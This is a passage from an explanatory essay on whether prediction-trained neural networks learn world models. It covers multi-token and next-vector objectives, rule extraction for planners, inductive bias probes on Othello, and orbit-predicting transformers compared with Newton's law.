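| Training objective | Compression | Valid routes, 75% random detours |
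|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.65 | 85% |
| Several tokens ahead | 0.64 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 0.71 | 95% |

Ordinary next-token training did better here than the 0.50 in the original study, and longer training may explain much of the difference. In the table, predicting several tokens helped with detours but not with compression, so the two tests measure different things.

Beckmann and colleagues compared the two next-token objectives in networks of equal size. With the next-vector loss added, a probe could recover 95% of streets, up from 82%. This makes sense because a street determines which intersection follows a move. Compression rose only from 0.523 to 0.556.

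Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show how training a model to predict several tokens ahead can go wrong. In their example, the only two routes in the data are A→C→E and B→D→E. A small linear model trained to predict one step ahead learned only the steps in the data. When they also trained it to predict two steps ahead, it strengthened the step from A to D, which never occurs. Both C and D lead to E, so training the model to predict E from A partly rewards a step to either one.

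Their remedy adds losses that tie each long-range forecast to the vector the network computes when it receives the real intermediate tokens. On the shortest-path taxi data, the best version raised compression from 0.108 to 0.143 and success with 1% detours from 69% to 73%. Distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. These are small changes compared with the effect of the training data. The network trained on altered shortest paths in 2024 had the same design and size as the one trained on random walks, but its compression was 0.05 and the other's was 0.50. (The random-walk data were also about three times as large.)

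Next-vector training made a bigger difference on some other tasks. On star graphs, Teoh and colleagues' networks found nearly every path, even on a graph with seven arms, where Hu and colleagues' design began to fail. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the method solved 55% of problems with new targets, compared with 33% for standard training. On ordinary language, it raised the average benchmark score of a model with 1.3 billion parameters only slightly, from 58.8% to 59.2%.

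Teoh and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to track the combined effect of a series of permutations of five items, using sequences of 12 tokens. The transformer failed on sequences of 36, but the small extra network that predicts the next vector was more than 95% accurate at that length when started from the transformer's first vector and then run alone. The extra network applies the same update at every step, whereas the transformer has only two layers however long the sequence is.

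### Extracting rules that a planner can use

If a network has learned how a world changes, we should be able to plan with what it has learned. Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner tested this in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models* (2025) on five standard planning problems, including stacking blocks and delivering packages. STRIPS describes each action by the facts it requires and the facts it makes true or false. For instance, stacking block A on block B requires that A is in the gripper and that nothing is on B.

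The networks received only lists of actions and learned to label each action as possible or impossible. Because they trained on labels, they weren't strictly predictive learners, although knowing which actions are possible amounts to knowing which tokens can come next. The lists also contained special actions that set the starting facts, and others that were possible only if a particular fact was true.

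These special actions let the researchers extract rules from the outputs alone. After each partial list, they checked which fact-testing actions the network labelled as possible to reconstruct the state. They then compared the states before and after each action. A fact counted as a requirement if it was true at least 95% of the times the action occurred, and the most frequent changes counted as the action's effects. An ordinary planning program then used these rules to solve new problems.

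With eight blocks, a standard transformer labelled every action correctly in 99% of its training lists, which had up to 50 steps, but in only 24% of lists of up to 200 steps. Rules extracted from its answers on short lists solved all the planning problems, while those extracted from its answers on long lists solved none.

A failure on long sequences therefore doesn't show that a network has learned the wrong rules. But the extraction helps the network considerably, because the researchers supply the list of facts and the form that rules must take, and the majority vote removes occasional errors. The network itself still fails on long sequences, even though the extracted program works at any length.

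A change of design also fixed the network. Whether an action is possible depends on the most recent action that affected each fact it requires. Núñez-Molina and colleagues replaced standard attention with stick-breaking attention, which favours the most recent match. The modified network labelled 99.8% of the long block-stacking lists correctly.

### The inductive bias probe

A network could also pass both of the 2024 tests without grouping histories by state. The six-entry table for the Zero-One-Random process stores 010 and 011 as separate entries with the same continuations. It has perfect compression and distinction, but nothing in it marks the two strings as leading to the same state.

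*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that can reveal this difference. The test is to train an already trained predictor a little further on a new task whose answers depend only on the state. For the Zero-One-Random process, the task could arbitrarily label each phase red or blue. If the training examples label 010 red, a predictor that represents the phase should also label 011 red, while the six-entry table gives no reason to do so.

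The test repeats this with many random sets of labels and computes two scores. One is high if histories in the same state receive the same answers, and the other is high if histories in different states often receive different ones. Vafa and colleagues call the test an inductive bias probe because it measures how the network extrapolates from limited data, which is what "inductive bias" means here. Unlike the probes discussed earlier, it doesn't read the activations.

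A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71. It scored 0.62 for telling different boards apart, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Networks of several designs were more likely to give the same answer to different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. When researchers trained one of these networks to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but had the right set of legal moves.

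These scores are hard to reconcile with probes that decode an Othello board almost perfectly. The theory of prediction offers one possible explanation, which is that an accurate predictor may keep more information about the history than it needs. The output layer can ignore the extra information during ordinary prediction, but further training on a few examples can tie the new labels to it. Two histories that lead to the same board may then get different answers even though the activations fully encode the board. Beckmann and colleagues add that a network can group states by their legal moves and still have a detailed map, as the taxi network did.

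### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

The best-known use of the probe concerns planets. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network trained to predict orbits, as Kepler did, would learn anything like Newton's law.

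They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true values, but it predicted the remaining values poorly.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, a program searched for the formula that best described the network's predicted forces, and it returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

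A search of this kind always returns some formula, so the cosines may not describe any calculation in the network. But they show that the network's answers followed no simple law that held across the samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaved as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks, and compare this to the "bag of heuristics" interpretation of Othello-GPT.

### Two steps of context or a hundred

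In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the set-up caused much of this failure. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens rather than as a number, and each token covered about 0.014 of the distance from the Earth to the sun. The tokens began with random vectors, so the network had to learn from the data that token 3,000 lies next to token 3,001. Even after training, a linear probe on the token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network can't accurately compute distances or the forces that depend on them.

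Liu and colleagues therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then grew quickly when a network continued from its own predictions, and the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more robust. With the best noise level, they predicted orbits more accurately than networks that used tokens.

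Newton's law still didn't appear until the researchers shortened the context. Under that law, the last two positions determine the next one:

next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² × acceleration

acceleration = −GM × (current position) / r³

Δt is the time between observations, and M is the mass of the sun, which sits at the origin. Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) between two observations. If it continued in a straight line at the same speed, it would next reach (1.020, 0.199). The acceleration is (−1, 0), and multiplying it by Δt² gives a shift of (−0.04, 0). This moves the predicted point to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

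A network that receives only two positions can't fit an ellipse through a long arc, so it needs something like this calculation. One that receives a hundred can work out the ellipse and continue along it. Liu and colleagues trained networks with both context lengths and used linear probes to look for forces and for the measurements of the ellipse:

| Context | Forces (R²) | Measurements of the ellipse (R²) |
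|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The long-context network predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise, but it represented the force less accurately. This counts against Sutskever's argument that predicting well means understanding the underlying reality, at least if that reality is the force.

### Whether fitting ellipses counts as structure

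Liu and colleagues describe the ellipse-fitting network as a curve-fitter that is "effectively memorizing the training distribution". "Memorizing" seems the wrong word. Unlike a lookup table, the network can continue orbits it never trained on, and its activations reduce a hundred positions to a few numbers that determine the rest of the orbit. The network therefore has a structured representation by the definition used for other networks.

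For these orbits, the two descriptions contain the same information, so an ideal predictor of undisturbed orbits could use either. Given the sun's mass, one can calculate a planet's ellipse from its position and velocity, or its velocity from the ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel.

The two methods give different predictions when something disturbs the orbit. If a rocket engine fires halfway through the sequence, a network that uses the last two positions needs only two observations after the burn to predict correctly again. A network that fits a single ellipse to the whole history would mix points from two different orbits. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that represents forces would work better in unfamiliar situations.

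They decoded forces from activations, while the 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network could use what it had learned on a new task.

Every orbit in the two-step network's training data had the same value of GM, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The network cannot infer the sun's mass from two positions, so it can only have stored the mass in its parameters, like the learner that stored its urns. If the sun were twice as heavy, the network would still predict the acceleration for the original mass, however many steps it observed. A network with a longer context could in principle work out the new mass from how the planet's path bends.
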